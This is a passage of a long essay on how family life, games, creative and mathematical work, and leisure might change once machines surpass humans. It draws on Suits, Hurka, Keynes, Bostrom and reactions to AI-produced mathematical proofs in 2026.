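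Altman's view that people "don't care very much about machines" looks too simple after these trials. When the British trial ended, 44 percent of participants chose to spend extra time saying goodbye to the AI. Most people still prefer other people, though, and nobody has measured anything like a collapse in family contact. This evidence comes from systems far short of superintelligence. A better companion might be harder to leave, or it might be better at persuading users to call their families.

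### Longer lives and artificial kin

Much longer lives would change families more than chatbots have. Amodei has suggested that powerful AI could help to double the human lifespan to about 150 years. If that happened, and people stayed healthy and had children at thirty, a newborn would have two parents aged 30, four grandparents aged 60, eight great-grandparents aged 90 and sixteen great-great-grandparents aged 120. She would have thirty living ancestors, and her family would span five generations. If every couple had only one child, she would have no siblings, aunts, uncles or cousins.

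Such a family would need new customs. A woman of sixty would still have parents and grandparents to defer to, and might not inherit her parents' house until she was 120. If people were ill during those added years, she might also have to nurse two parents and four grandparents. The U.S. Census Bureau notes that healthy life expectancy has so far risen more slowly than total life expectancy.

People might also come to count artificial minds as relatives if they became convinced that these minds had feelings and interests. Families already include people unrelated by blood, through marriage and adoption. Attitudes can change quickly. In the British trial, on a 100-point scale from tool to friend, people who talked to the eager versions for a month rated their AI 14 points closer to a friend than people who talked to the distant versions did. They also became somewhat more likely to believe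 that AI is conscious, though most still doubted it.

Kinship requires more than friendliness, however. Relatives have duties to each other, and a family can neglect an adopted brother. If an artificial mind could suffer, a family that took one in would have duties to it, and a company that sold it would be selling a member of the family. If it could not suffer, people might still grieve when it was switched off, but it would not have cared about them.

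### Family life in 2040

Some facts about family life in 2040 are already settled. Everyone who will be over fourteen by then has been born, and nobody will have lived to 150. An only child who is now forty is also very unlikely to gain a sibling.

Family life in 2040 could easily pass the activity standard, since parents will still read to their children and quarrel with their own parents. It could also pass the time standard if most adults still have jobs. If paid work has gone, it would fail the time standard, though perhaps because people have more time for each other, like the invented worker whose hours of care rose from two a day to four. If medicine has learned to prevent dementia, family life would have changed greatly by the welfare standard, and most families would welcome the change.

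It is harder to predict how much say parents will have over who teaches and befriends their children. They could keep as much as they have now, or a few companies' AI systems could make many of those decisions for them.

Family life would probably fail the role standard if the transition were complete by then. Parents would no longer support their children by working, children would learn most subjects better from a machine, and a relative in trouble would turn first to a public income or an AI adviser. Some families would choose to keep doing part of this work themselves, as communities that limit technology do now. Small children would still need someone steady to love them, the one family job that nobody has shown a machine could do in a parent's place.

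## Games and creative work when machines are better at both

Chess players have ratings and novelists compete for prizes, while mothers aren't ranked at all. Machines now beat everyone at chess and Go, yet people still play both. This only partly supports the idea that people will go on writing songs and proving theorems in much the same spirit once machines do those better too, because creative work has only some of the features that keep people playing games.

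### Unnecessary obstacles

In *The Elements of Sport*, the philosopher Bernard Suits (1973) argued that every game, including chess, has four elements. Many philosophers had thought that nobody could define the word "game", because Ludwig Wittgenstein held that games had no single feature in common.

| Element | What Suits means by it | In chess |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | A state of affairs that someone could bring about without playing the game | The enemy king stands under attack with no escape |
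| Permitted means | The ways of reaching the goal that the rules allow | Legal moves, one at a time, that the player thinks of unaided |
| Rules | Prohibitions on more efficient ways of reaching the goal | No lifting the king into a corner, no moving twice, no advice |
| Attitude | Accepting the rules just so that the activity can take place | Wanting to play chess, and not merely to see a king trapped |

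Suits also gave a shorter version, which he called only approximately accurate: playing a game is "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles."

A player who reaches a game's goal by means the rules don't allow has not won. Suits pointed out that shooting a boxer would keep him on the floor for a count of ten but wouldn't win the match. Similarly, someone who traps his opponent's king by rearranging the pieces while the opponent is out of the room hasn't won at chess.

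Suits explained the players' attitude with two travellers. Smith wants to get from A to C for a good concert, so a rule against taking the short way through B only annoys him. Jones is racing Robinson to C. He has no particular interest in being there, but he wants to arrive first without going through B, so a new motorway through B would be of no use to him, though it would delight Smith.

A chess program is much better than a person at trapping kings, but chess players had already agreed to do without better methods. As the New Statesman (2019) put it in a discussion of the same idea, they don't wish they could move their rooks diagonally. Similarly, cars have been faster than sprinters for more than a century, but they haven't made the 100 metres pointless.

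In his reply to Altman, Mowshowitz wrote that people want to see two humans play chess, so the players have to be "fully unplugged, or the exercise loses its meaning."

But this protection depends on enforcement. A referee will notice a boxer with a gun, but a chess player can hide a phone that plays better than the world champion. In 2019 a grandmaster admitted using a phone in a toilet during a tournament in Strasbourg. Organisers now scan players for devices, and chess websites compare members' moves with a computer's. Machines can therefore damage a game by making cheating easy, even though their superior play doesn't damage it.

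### Why difficulty might matter

Suits's definition explains how games survive but not why they are worth playing. Hurka and Tasioulas gave rival answers in *Games and the Good*. Hurka argued that doing something difficult is good in itself. For most people, building up a business is an achievement and tying a shoelace is not, mainly because building up a business is harder. Hurka saw a further good in playing for the sake of the challenge, because the player then loves a good thing for the quality that makes it good.

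He illustrated the value of difficulty with a simple model. Give each goal that a person achieves one unit of value, plus one more for every other goal achieved as a means to it. Seven unconnected goals are then worth 7 units. Now arrange seven goals in a pyramid, so that four at the bottom serve two in the middle, and those two serve one at the top. The bottom goals are worth 1 each, the middle ones 3 each and the top one 7, which gives

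(4 × 1) + (2 × 3) + (1 × 7) = 17

A chess player who gives up a pawn to open a line for her rook, so that the rook can help trap the king, has a hierarchy of goals, each serving the next. That hierarchy has just as many levels even if a computer could have found a better plan. Hurka's argument therefore gives chess players no reason to stop playing because machines are better.

John Tasioulas objected that the main good in games is play, not achievement. A grandmother who plays snap with a five-year-old achieves nothing difficult, but few people would say she had wasted the afternoon. According to *Games and the Good Life*, he holds that playing must already be good in some way before success at it can be worth anything. That seems right in some cases. Learning to recite a railway timetable backwards while juggling would take skill and years of practice, but most of us would doubt that it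 was worth doing. *Games and the Good Life* finds some insight in both views but argues that neither is exactly right. The dispute makes little difference to chess, which is still difficult and fun when machines play it better.

It makes more difference outside games, because Hurka also thought that games were a lesser good than equally difficult work with a valuable result. He wrote that we should admire Garry Kasparov, but not as much as Nelson Mandela. If people could cure diseases by pushing a button, someone could still go through the steps of practising medicine as a kind of game. But unlike a chess player, she would lose the valuable result of her work, because none of her patients would otherwise have stayed ill.

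### Chess and Go after defeat

Chess has become more popular since 1997, when Kasparov, then world champion, lost a match to IBM's computer Deep Blue. Chess.com, the largest chess site, passed 100 million members in December 2022 and 200 million in 2025. Many of these accounts are idle, but more than 10 million members were active on one day in January 2023. The pandemic, a television drama about a chess prodigy, and players who stream their games probably did more for this boom than computers did, but people did not lose interest in chess after machines mastered it.

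For a while, a person and a computer together played better chess than either did alone. In 1998 Kasparov organised a match in León, Spain, in which he and Veselin Topalov could both consult computers. Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers a month earlier, but this match ended 3–3, apparently because the machines made up for Topalov's weaker calculation. In 2005 two American amateurs with three computers won an online tournament against teams that included grandmasters. But programs kept improving until, as Mowshowitz wrote, the humans "no longer added anything."

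The governing body of correspondence chess allows players to use computers. As a result, leading players now draw nearly all their games, and few people watch.

Machines have changed how people play Go. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol by four games to one. Minkyu Shin and colleagues studied the consequences in a 2023 PNAS paper, analysing more than 5.8 million moves made by professional players between 1950 and 2021. For each move, they used a superhuman program to estimate the player's chance of winning after the move played and after the move the program rated best, and they counted a smaller gap between the two as a better decision.

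Professional players' decisions had improved little for decades, then became clearly better after superhuman programs appeared. Players also made more novel moves, ones that nobody on record had made in the same position, and those novel moves became better on average. This is good evidence that people can learn from a machine they can't beat. The measure favours imitation, because the program that judged the moves was the same kind that players had been learning from. But copying a few well-known openings would not obviously produce more novel moves.

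Lee retired in November 2019, at 36. He told the news agency Yonhap that even if he became number one, there was an entity that nobody could defeat. He had also been in a dispute with the Korean professional players' association, so AlphaGo may not have been the only reason. But in 2024 he told The New York Times that losing had felt like the collapse of his whole world and that he could no longer enjoy the game.

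This is a puzzle on Suits's account, because AlphaGo didn't stop Lee from playing Go or beating other people at it. Suits offered an answer of sorts by separating a player's goals within a game from the goals people bring to it from the rest of life, such as wealth and glory. Lee seems to have wanted to be the best there was, which is a goal from outside the game. He also told The New York Times that people used to be in awe of creativity and originality, and that much of that awe had gone since AI arrived. He had been exploring Go as well as playing it. Once a machine had explored it further, he could still beat other people, but he could no longer expect to find something in the game that was new to everyone.

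### What the customer wants

Lee's loss was more like an artist's or a scientist's than an ordinary chess player's. Creative work can offer its maker at least three things, which machines affect in different ways. These are the difficulty and pleasure of making something, being the first to find or produce it, and being read, in the sense that other people give the work their attention, whether it is a novel, a song or a proof.

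A person can enjoy making something, and be the first to make it, without giving much to other people. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, the mathematician David Bessis writes that he never wrote down his best theorem. He recalls that the proof came to him one morning in Lausanne, just before he gave a talk, and that he only had time to add an informal remark at the bottom of his last slide. He had the pleasure of finding the proof and was presumably the first to find it, but he gave other mathematicians almost nothing to read.

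Machines threaten creators' chances of being read or heard because creative work usually has a customer. Nobody needs a checkmate, but people do need book covers, wedding songs and instructions for assembling a wardrobe. A composer may be like Jones, who wants to make the journey the hard way. Many of her listeners are like Smith, who just wants to hear the concert. They haven't accepted any rule against efficient means, so they welcome a machine that gives them what they want.

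Experiments show that most people care who made a work, though not very much. In 2025 Wouter Haverals and Meredith Martin took passages from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a book that retells one trivial incident in many styles, and had the AI model GPT-4 write its own versions. They asked 556 people to choose between the two, with correct labels, false labels or none. Labelling a passage as human-written made people 13.7 percentage points more likely to prefer it, whoever had written it. Thirteen AI models given the same task showed a bias of 34.3 percentage points in favour of the human label.

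Manav Raj, Justin Berg and Robert Seamans ran sixteen experiments on creative writing with more than 27,000 people. On average, people rated a text about 6 percent lower when they were told that AI had produced it. This small penalty persisted through most of the researchers' attempts to reduce it.

A penalty of that size is unlikely to protect anyone's income. Suppose that it applied to prices, which is a large assumption. A café willing to pay £100 for a month of background music by human musicians would then pay up to £94 for equally good music from a machine. If the machine's music cost £5, the café would still buy it.

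These experiments may understate how much authorship matters, because the participants mostly judged short pieces by strangers rather than songs by a singer they had followed for fifteen years or drawings by their own children.

In November 2025, the streaming service Deezer reported that it was receiving about 50,000 fully machine-made tracks a day, or 34 percent of all new uploads. These tracks accounted for only about 0.5 percent of listening, and Deezer judged up to 70 percent of those plays to be fraudulent, generated by bots to collect royalties. But in a survey that Deezer commissioned from the polling company Ipsos, 97 percent of 9,000 people failed a test in which they had to tell machine-made tracks from human ones. If listeners can't hear the difference, they need honest labels to stay loyal to human musicians.

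In a 2025 University of Cambridge survey of 258 British novelists, 39 percent said that AI had already reduced their income, and about 85 percent expected it to do so in future. These are the novelists' own judgements, and many had other reasons to be short of money. Surveys for the Authors' Licensing and Collecting Society found that the typical income of British authors who spend at least half their working time writing fell from £12,330 in 2006 to £7,000 in 2022, and ChatGPT did not appear until the end of that period.

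### Paying for the author

Cowen predicted in his talk at Google DeepMind that audiences would pay for human authorship itself. He expects AI to beat philosophers easily at anything like proving a conjecture in logic. He therefore thinks philosophers and musicians will put as much personal meaning into their work as they can, and will do things "where people care that it was done by a human." His examples include Taylor Swift, who sings about love as a woman who has just got married, an experience a machine couldn't have had even if it might write a better song.

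Cowen has acted on this himself by writing less and making about two and a half times as many in-person appearances as he did before GPT-4 came out.

The chess boom supports him, since people watch Magnus Carlsen and not the stronger programs. So does the small share of listening that goes to machine-made music. But he also expects fewer creators, each more important, and thinks it will become harder to start out as an intellectual. Some will need support from companies, rich patrons or a working spouse. Fame also goes to only a few people at a time. People who write jingles, translate manuals or illustrate school textbooks have never sold their life stories along with their work, and their customers may not know their names.

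A world with superintelligence could still be good for people who create without expecting to be paid. Amateur choirs have never competed with professional recordings, and their members mostly sing because they enjoy it. An amateur novelist still has her own novel when a machine writes a better one, because there was never a single correct novel to find. Scientific discovery is different because a mathematical problem, for example, has a definite answer, and only one person or group can be the first to find it.

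### Mathematics in autumn 2026

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that its models had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. On 6 October it released 722 papers with full or partial solutions to about 372 open problems. Each proof took about three hours of computing time, according to Daily Maverick's *Crossed Wires* (2026). Some of the papers later needed correction, as The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’* (2026) reported, but several results would have been the achievement of a career. Levent Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis with Claude followed on 20 November.

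Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, suggested that the proof might be mathematics' "Move 37", after a move by AlphaGo in its second game against Lee Sedol that human experts at first took for a mistake. The comparison is apt, but mathematicians had more to lose than Go players because they had spent decades trying to find out whether conjectures such as Riemann's were true, and their jobs, grants and reputations depended on finding out first.

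Many mathematicians described the October release as a bereavement. Hugo Duminil-Copin, who won the Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, in 2022, cried so hard that he woke his daughter. Daily Maverick reports that the release settled every major open problem he had mentioned in public. Alain Valette said that the questions behind 46 years of his career were gone. Matt Zaremsky, who had worked on the Boone–Higman conjecture for four years, compared his group to archaeologists slowly uncovering a dinosaur skeleton until a rich company blasted the site with dynamite and handed them the bones.

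These are losses of being first, which was never something to rely on. A rival could always prove a mathematician's theorem before she did. But the rival would usually have taken years and left plenty of other problems untouched, whereas here hundreds were solved in one night.

Tasmin Chu, who is early in her career, described a different loss. She was grieving less for the answer to her problem, about a process called percolation, than for the years of quiet thinking she had expected to spend on it. Terence Tao, perhaps the best-known living mathematician, compared the release to a spoiler, which suggests that losing the chance to be first can damage the creative process too. Windows on Theory's *Math after AI* (2026), by someone whose favourite activity was to sit and think about mathematical questions, describes the feeling of "exploring the unknown by only using your mind." Chu could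 refuse to read the machine's proof and go on thinking, as someone can do a crossword without turning to the answers, but she would no longer be exploring what nobody knew.

The computer scientist Dana Moshkovitz had the experience in a milder form. She had worked towards proving the Unique Games Conjecture, a central claim about which problems are hard even to solve approximately, for as long as her husband, Scott Aaronson, had known her. Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that their nine-year-old son taunted her because a robot had solved it. She could feel vindicated, since many colleagues had doubted that the conjecture was true. But she found the machine's proof bizarre and thought there might be another with a more natural construction. Finding it would be a real result, though it would answer a smaller question than the one she started with.

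Three weeks before the October release, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* that he didn't expect ever again to prove a theorem "because I'm actually needed to prove it." If he did prove one, it would be for enjoyment or edification, which is close to an amateur chess player's reason for playing.

Some people think we could happily keep doing mathematics even if machines were better at it. The Week's *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* quotes the New York University mathematician Nestor Guillen as saying that people will no more give up solving problems than they will stop dancing or writing poetry. The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* raises the possibility that mathematics will become a pastime, like chess.

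The mathematician Eugenia Cheng went further and denied that the machine had been doing mathematics. In a passage quoted in The Week, she compared it to building a helicopter, flying it up Everest and calling that mountaineering. By Suits's definition she is right about mountaineering, because a climber wants to get to the top by climbing. But standing on a summit matters little apart from the climb, whereas mathematicians wanted to know whether the Riemann hypothesis was true. Many other results assume it, and the machine gave the people who needed to rely on those results the answer they were waiting for.

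Mathematicians could still honour human achievements separately, as sports do. Hours after Alpöge's announcement, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil announced that Alessandro Maria Masullo had written a 900-page draft proof of the same hypothesis without AI. Understanding AI reports that mathematicians are still working through it, and Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* says that substantial gaps remained. If Masullo fills them, he may be the first person to prove the hypothesis without AI. That would be an astonishing feat, but people would already know that the hypothesis was true, so they would learn from him only how he proved it.

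The supply of open problems might also be hard to maintain. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), a collection of responses on a blog run by mathematicians, Henry Wilton called open problems a resource that the community had built up over decades or even centuries. They give mathematicians long-term goals and a measure of progress. Defector adds that mathematicians come up with new conjectures while struggling with old ones, so solving everything quickly could also leave them with fewer good new questions. Machines might supply new questions, but if they also answered them within hours, those questions would not give Chu her years of thinking.

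This is one reason for the anger at OpenAI. The Association for Human Mathematics' *AHM Statement on OpenAI’s October 6 Release of Mathematical Documents* (2026) says that mathematicians "did not ask for this work to be done." More than two dozen Fields medallists had already signed an open letter warning that the industry's rush to solve problems could undermine the purpose of mathematics, according to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*.

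András Juhász, an Oxford mathematician who admits that he fears for his own job, disagrees with part of this. He argued in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026) that people should preserve the human ability to understand and explore mathematics, but should not keep problems unsolved just to protect a familiar way of working. His argument is persuasive where the answers are useful. Few people would sympathize with a cancer researcher who wanted the disease left uncured so that she could keep studying it. The case for answering quickly is weaker in pure mathematics, because much of it has no urgent use, although some has found practical applications much later.

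### Understanding what a machine has found

Many mathematicians have concluded that theorems were never the main purpose of their work. Collas (2026), in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, calls theorems and proofs the residue of the work and human understanding its product. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that something must be shareable and give people insight to count as a proof. That is a proposal about how to use the word "proof", and a computer's check that the steps are valid still establishes that the Riemann hypothesis is true. But they are right that people wanted insight as well as confirmation.

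The Riemann proof was 17 million lines of computer code. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who has long championed computer-checked proofs, as saying that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". Bryna Kra, a former president of the American Mathematical Society, thinks the ideas are buried in the AI proofs she has seen, according to the Greek newspaper Oikonomikos Tachydromos, so someone has to dig them out.

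Tao had recommended this work before the October release. In a lecture McBurnett quotes, he argued that mathematicians should care less about solving a problem first and more about digesting proofs, which includes explaining them, checking them and replacing the first proof with the right one. In the terms used here, he wants them to trade some of the prestige of being first for being read.

This plan is sensible for 2026, but it may not last. Digesting proofs is mental work, which a superintelligent system would by definition do better than people. Moshkovitz found the Unique Games paper so badly written that nobody could read it without AI help, and she asked OpenAI's model Astra to piece together claims from different parts of it. Within about ten days, people had compressed the Riemann proof to 300,000 lines, and Fields medallists were starting to understand it, according to Defector.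 The period when humans are needed to explain what machines have found could be as short as the period when teams of humans and computers were the best chess players.

However good machines become, they can't understand mathematics on a person's behalf. If a machine understood percolation for Chu, she would be as puzzled as before. Understanding, like playing chess, only counts if the person does it. But unlike checkmate, understanding is worth having for its own sake, so mathematics would still offer people more than an ordinary game does, even if there were no discoveries left for them to make.

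The October testimonies may overstate how bad things will be. Proofs and Prompts began collecting reactions within two days of the release, and asked for gut feelings. Duminil-Copin recovered fairly quickly. He said that anyone whose house is destroyed will cry, but can then build another that is just as beautiful, and he now sees a chance for mathematicians to return to spreading knowledge among other scientists, teachers and the public. The topologist Roman Sauer was stunned to find that OpenAI had used one of his favourite tricks in two almost unrelated solutions, but concluded that mathematicians should broaden their view of what they do instead of retreating to whatever still seems human.

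A Fields medallist with a secure post can start again more easily than a student can. According to Boston Review's *Knowledge Collapse* (2026), the Belgian mathematician Pierre Deligne said he chose his career when he learned that "one could earn one's living by playing". Universities paid for the play partly because they could not get the theorems it produced any other way. The mathematician Hannah Fry, quoted in The Week, asks how anyone will justify funding a department if machines can produce theorems faster and more cheaply.

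Chess players can still earn a living because audiences and sponsors will pay to watch people play, but hardly anyone pays to watch a person do mathematics. Teaching could support some mathematicians, at least while students prefer human teachers. But following a hard proof, let alone enjoying one, takes years of practice, and Henry Bradford wrote in the October collection that bright young people may no longer have enough incentive to put in those years. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto told a reporter in August that human expertise in mathematics might be lost altogether (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). In that case, anyone could in principle still enjoy understanding a proof, but perhaps nobody would have the training to do so.

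## Leisure when no human work is needed

Few people earn their living by playing, as Pierre Deligne said he did. Most work mainly because they need the money, and many would happily stop if they kept receiving it. If machines did all the necessary work, these people would gain about forty free hours a week. The economist John Maynard Keynes thought they would find the extra free time surprisingly hard to bear.

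### Keynes's fifteen-hour week

Keynes predicted in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930) that within a hundred years people in the richer countries would be four to eight times better off, and that getting enough to live on would no longer be humanity's main problem. He thought people would still need some work to be content, so they would share what was left in three-hour shifts or a fifteen-hour week.

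Keynes felt dread as well as hope, because people had evolved to struggle for a living and might suffer a general "nervous breakdown" when the struggle ended. His evidence was the wives of well-off men, who no longer had to cook, clean and mend, got little pleasure from these tasks once they were unnecessary, and could find nothing they liked better. He also quoted the epitaph of a charwoman who looked forward to doing nothing for ever and ever in a heaven full of sweet music, where she would leave the singing to others. Keynes thought that only the singers would find such a life tolerable, and that few people can sing.

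Keynes forecast the growth in wealth well but overestimated how far working hours would fall. Crafts (2021), in *The 15-Hour Week*, calculated that British output per person in 2011 was already a little over five times its 1931 level. But men's average working week, with holidays spread across the year, had fallen only from 48 hours to about 35.

Keynes himself gave one likely reason. He distinguished needs that people feel whatever their neighbours have, such as hunger, from the need to feel superior to their neighbours, which he thought might be insatiable. A family that wants the best house in the street can't get it by growing richer at the same rate as everyone else. Friedman (2015), in *Work and Consumption in an Era of Unbalanced Technological Advance*, mainly blamed inequality, because the income of most families rose much more slowly than average output. Inequality can't be the whole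 explanation, because highly educated men gained more than most from its rise, yet Crafts reports that by 2014 they did slightly more paid work than men with little education.

### Leisure saved for old age

People gained much more leisure, but much of it came at the end of their lives. In *Catching Up with the Economy*, Fogel (1999) estimated that an American spent 182,100 hours of a lifetime earning a living in about 1880 and 122,400 in about 1995, a fall of a third even though lives had become much longer. Lifetime hours for voluntary activities rose from 43,800 to 176,100. Of that gain, 72,600 hours came from longer lives and 59,700 from less work.

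A column in The Korea Herald describes Fogel's totals as hours worked for pay, but they seem to include travel to work and chores as well. His average day in 1880 had 8.5 hours of work, one hour of travel to work and two hours of chores. His lifetime total implies about 44 years of such days, which come to about 137,000 hours of work alone, or about 185,000 with travel and chores.

Ramey and Francis (2009), in *A Century of Work and Leisure*, found that Americans gained much less leisure, only four or five hours a week over a hundred years. Women's working hours rose about as much as men's fell, and young people mostly replaced work with school. Fogel's daily figures are for men who headed households, which probably explains part of the difference.

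According to Crafts's figures for Britain, a man of 20 could expect 169,152 waking hours outside paid work over the rest of his life in 1931, and 267,959 in 2011. About 69 percent of the increase came in retirement. His free time before retirement grew by only 21 percent, and more than half of that growth came from longer holidays. These hours include housework, which men now do more of. Total hours outside paid work rose by about 58 percent, but leisure alone rose by about 42 percent.

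The main reason for this pattern is that men lived longer than experts in the 1930s expected. Longer lives account for about three-quarters of the increase in the time a young man could expect to spend retired. Long retirements also help to keep the working week long, because it is hard to save enough for twenty years without wages by working fifteen hours a week.

### Why it would not be a long holiday

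A teacher enjoys her holiday partly because it contrasts with her job. She stays in a hotel where other people are working, and she knows that her pupils will need her in September. After the transition to superintelligence, nobody would need her to return to work, so her leisure would lose that contrast.

Volunteering wouldn't fully solve the problem. Keynes expected that working for others would remain reasonable after working for oneself had stopped being so. That was true in a world where some people were rich and others were still poor. A surgeon who inherited a fortune in 1990 could save lives by operating for free in a poor country. If machines operated better than she did, her patients would be safer with the machines.

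Leisure would also begin at 20 instead of 65. A retired bus driver has stories, skills and former colleagues from forty years of work, while a young person who had never worked would have to get these elsewhere.

Universal leisure might be less lonely than a private holiday, though. In 2014 the sociologists Cristobal Young and Chaeyoon Lim studied the moods of more than 500,000 Americans who had answered a daily Gallup poll. They found that unemployed people's moods improved at weekends about as much as workers' did, largely because they spent more time with friends and family who were off work. The unemployed translator who can swim on a Tuesday may be lonely now, but he would have company if everyone else were free too.

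### Shallow and deep redundancy

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, known for warning about the dangers of superintelligence, considered the best case in *Deep Utopia* (2024). He supposed that people build it safely, use it well, and reach a "post-instrumental" condition in which human effort is no longer needed for any practical purpose.

Hammerton (2024), in a review also titled *Deep Utopia*, explains that Bostrom distinguishes two stages of redundancy. In shallow redundancy, machines do all the jobs, and Bostrom thinks people could cope fairly well if schools and customs taught them to enjoy conversation, nature, sport, art and hobbies. In deep redundancy, much of what people do in their free time also loses its practical point.

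Technology could remove the practical reasons for many things people do outside work. Many people run to stay fit, but tiny robots might one day condition their bodies while they slept. People would not need to study a language or a branch of mathematics if they could have it put straight into their brains. Shopping would be a waste of effort if a machine knew a person's tastes well enough to choose better than they could. Arena Magazine's *A Solved World* describes Bostrom's hardest case, a child who would be better off with an AI nanny than with her own parents.

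Bostrom argues that many activities people think they value for their own sake are valued because they are useful. A man who says he loves running may stop once it no longer helps his heart. Others would keep running and learn that they value running itself.

Deep redundancy requires far more than machines that outperform people at mental work. For example, nobody knows how to write a language into a brain, and people might refuse the operation even if it were possible. Machines could start to make parenting redundant earlier, because that would require no change to human bodies, although the care of small children may be an exception.

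### Bostrom's five replies

Bostrom offers what The Independent calls "five rings of defence" against a pointless life. The first is pleasure, since technology could let people feel wonderful all the time. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* observes that this would make a pointless life less bad, because nobody would have to be bored or miserable. But it doesn't help someone who wants her life to matter and objects to being given a false feeling that it does.

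People with improved minds could spend centuries on rich experiences such as studying Shakespeare or physics, and machines could keep supplying new works. We don't usually think a scholar has wasted her life if she reads great books with deep understanding but adds nothing to them. Even if the profound works ran out, Bostrom thinks people could keep enjoying milder pleasures, so that the 162,330th cup of tea might be as good as one a hundred years earlier. A life spent appreciating things would suit the charwoman, who was content to listen, better than someone who wanted to sing.

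People can turn to activities they do for their own sake, such as climbing a mountain when a helicopter could have taken them up. Astral Codex Ten doubts that sport would survive complete knowledge of the human body. If a computer could tell every weightlifter exactly how much he could lift after two years of perfect training, the contest would be dull. If people could also buy better bodies, the richest competitor might always win. These are good objections to championships, but they matter less to a father who walks up a hill with his daughter. His problem is that the walk may make no difference to anyone else, even if it is enjoyable.

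People could make a difference by adopting purposes, or by accepting ones that others set for them. In an example from an Astral Codex Ten review, one person pledges to be sad unless another climbs Everest, so that the climb will spare someone sadness. The review calls such solutions a little gimmicky, and prefers a sporting competition that a whole community cares about. That is more convincing because the supporters already want their team to win and aren't pretending to care just to give the players something to do. An adopted purpose works as long as people can take it seriously, which gets harder the more obviously someone invented it to keep them busy.

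Real danger might help, and Bostrom briefly suggests places where no machine would rescue anyone. But Astral Codex Ten asks what should happen when a climber lying in a crevasse changes his mind and begs for help. Most of us would want to send the machine, and once climbers knew that, the danger would no longer be real.

Bostrom's last reply relies on ties to other people and traditions. A machine can't fast on Yom Kippur for someone, and if a grandmother hoped that her descendants would remember her, only they can do it. The Independent mentions looking after a loved one and making a gift by hand. This reply is the best of the five, because the other person wants a particular person to do it. But it may not occupy all of people's free time, and it offers least to people without close family, faith or community. It is also harder to defend when the other person's welfare is at stake. A father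 who insists on teaching his son to read, when a machine would teach him better, may be doing it partly for himself.

Whether the five together would make a life meaningful depends on what meaning requires. The philosopher Thaddeus Metz holds that a meaningful life must produce something of value in the world, which people could not do if their efforts were wholly redundant. Bostrom asks why it isn't enough to love and appreciate what is good. Hammerton thinks Bostrom has found a plausible theory on which it would be enough, but points out that Bostrom doesn't defend it systematically against rival theories or work out how much beauty and pleasure would make up for a loss of meaning.

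### The Grasshopper's utopia

Bernard Suits, who defined games as voluntary attempts to overcome unnecessary obstacles, imagined a similar world in his 1978 book *The Grasshopper*. In Aesop's fable, the grasshopper plays all summer and starves in winter. Suits's Grasshopper chooses to die rather than work, and defends his choice by describing a utopia where machines supply every good instantly, nobody has psychological troubles, and people already know everything they wanted to know. Since nobody there needs to do anything, the Grasshopper concludes that only games would be left, and that they must therefore be what makes the ideal life worth living.

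People in this utopia could still do what looks like work. A man who missed carpentry could build a house by hand, even though he could get one by pressing a button. A scientist could choose not to look up a known answer and try to work it out again. But they would be playing at carpentry and science, much as Tasmin Chu would be playing at mathematics if she kept thinking about percolation without reading the machine's proof.

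Suits's claim that only games would remain seems too narrow. Two friends talking by the sea aren't overcoming any obstacle, and neither is a woman listening to a song. His argument explains what would happen to effort better than it explains what would happen to everything else.

Suits also saw a danger in his own utopia. At the end of the book the Grasshopper has a vision of people who realise that their lives are games and can't bear it. They persuade themselves that houses built by hand are better than houses built by machines, and that long-solved problems still need solving. Eventually they ban the machines. Their days hardly change, but they now believe that people depend on their work.

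### What Katja Grace expects to miss

Katja Grace, who studied sudden jumps in technology for AI Impacts, described the same loss more personally in 2023. She put the chance of AI causing human extinction in the coming decades at perhaps 10 to 20 percent, but she was more distressed than that risk alone would explain, because she found it hard to imagine life going well even if everyone survived. She expected AI to end or badly disrupt writing, thinking, learning, making things, explaining things to people, working out how to achieve things and taking pride in skills. She also listed being able to tell easily what is conscious, and "friendships where you can be of any use to one another".

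Friends do each other many small favors, such as reading a job application, recommending a plumber or giving a ride to the airport. If machines did all this better, friends would still have jokes, memories and company, but fewer reasons to call and fewer chances to show that they can be relied on.

Several people answered her, and one good reply is that nearly everyone is already worse than somebody else at everything they do. A keen amateur chess player would lose to a grandmaster nine times out of ten and still enjoys the game, and a student can love learning what her teachers have known for years. This reply explains well why people could still enjoy learning and take pride in their skills, but it is less convincing about whether they could still be useful. Someone can help a friend cook dinner because the better cooks in Paris aren't in the friend's kitchen, but a superintelligent assistant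 would be.

Another reply is that people could have made a similar lament at the start of the industrial revolution, yet few would now choose to go back. Grace wasn't sure that earlier generations had felt as she did. If they had, she thought they were often right that things they liked would disappear, which was sad even if the change was good overall. She mainly feared that powerful processes would replace everything in her life while she had little say, and that the replacements might not be good and nobody could undo them. She suspected that people would be much less calm about a smaller change they could picture clearly, such as having to move to New York City.

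Some thought friendships would benefit because people would have more time for them. This is plausible, and it is supported by the fact that unemployed people are more cheerful at weekends, when more of their friends are free. But people make many of their friends while doing something necessary together, such as working or taking children to school, so they would need new occasions to meet.

The psychologist Paul Bloom doubts that life would become too easy. In *Assistant to the Regional Manager*, he recalls an old colleague who had tears in his eyes when he talked about never becoming a full professor, even though the promotion would have brought him no extra money and more of the committees he hated. Bloom argues that other people will go on causing such struggle however rich everyone becomes, so "we might be miserable, but we won't be bored." The colleague had the kind of need that Keynes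 called insatiable. It would give people something to strive for, but it wouldn't restore what Grace is afraid of losing, because competing with a rival for a promotion doesn't help a friend in need.

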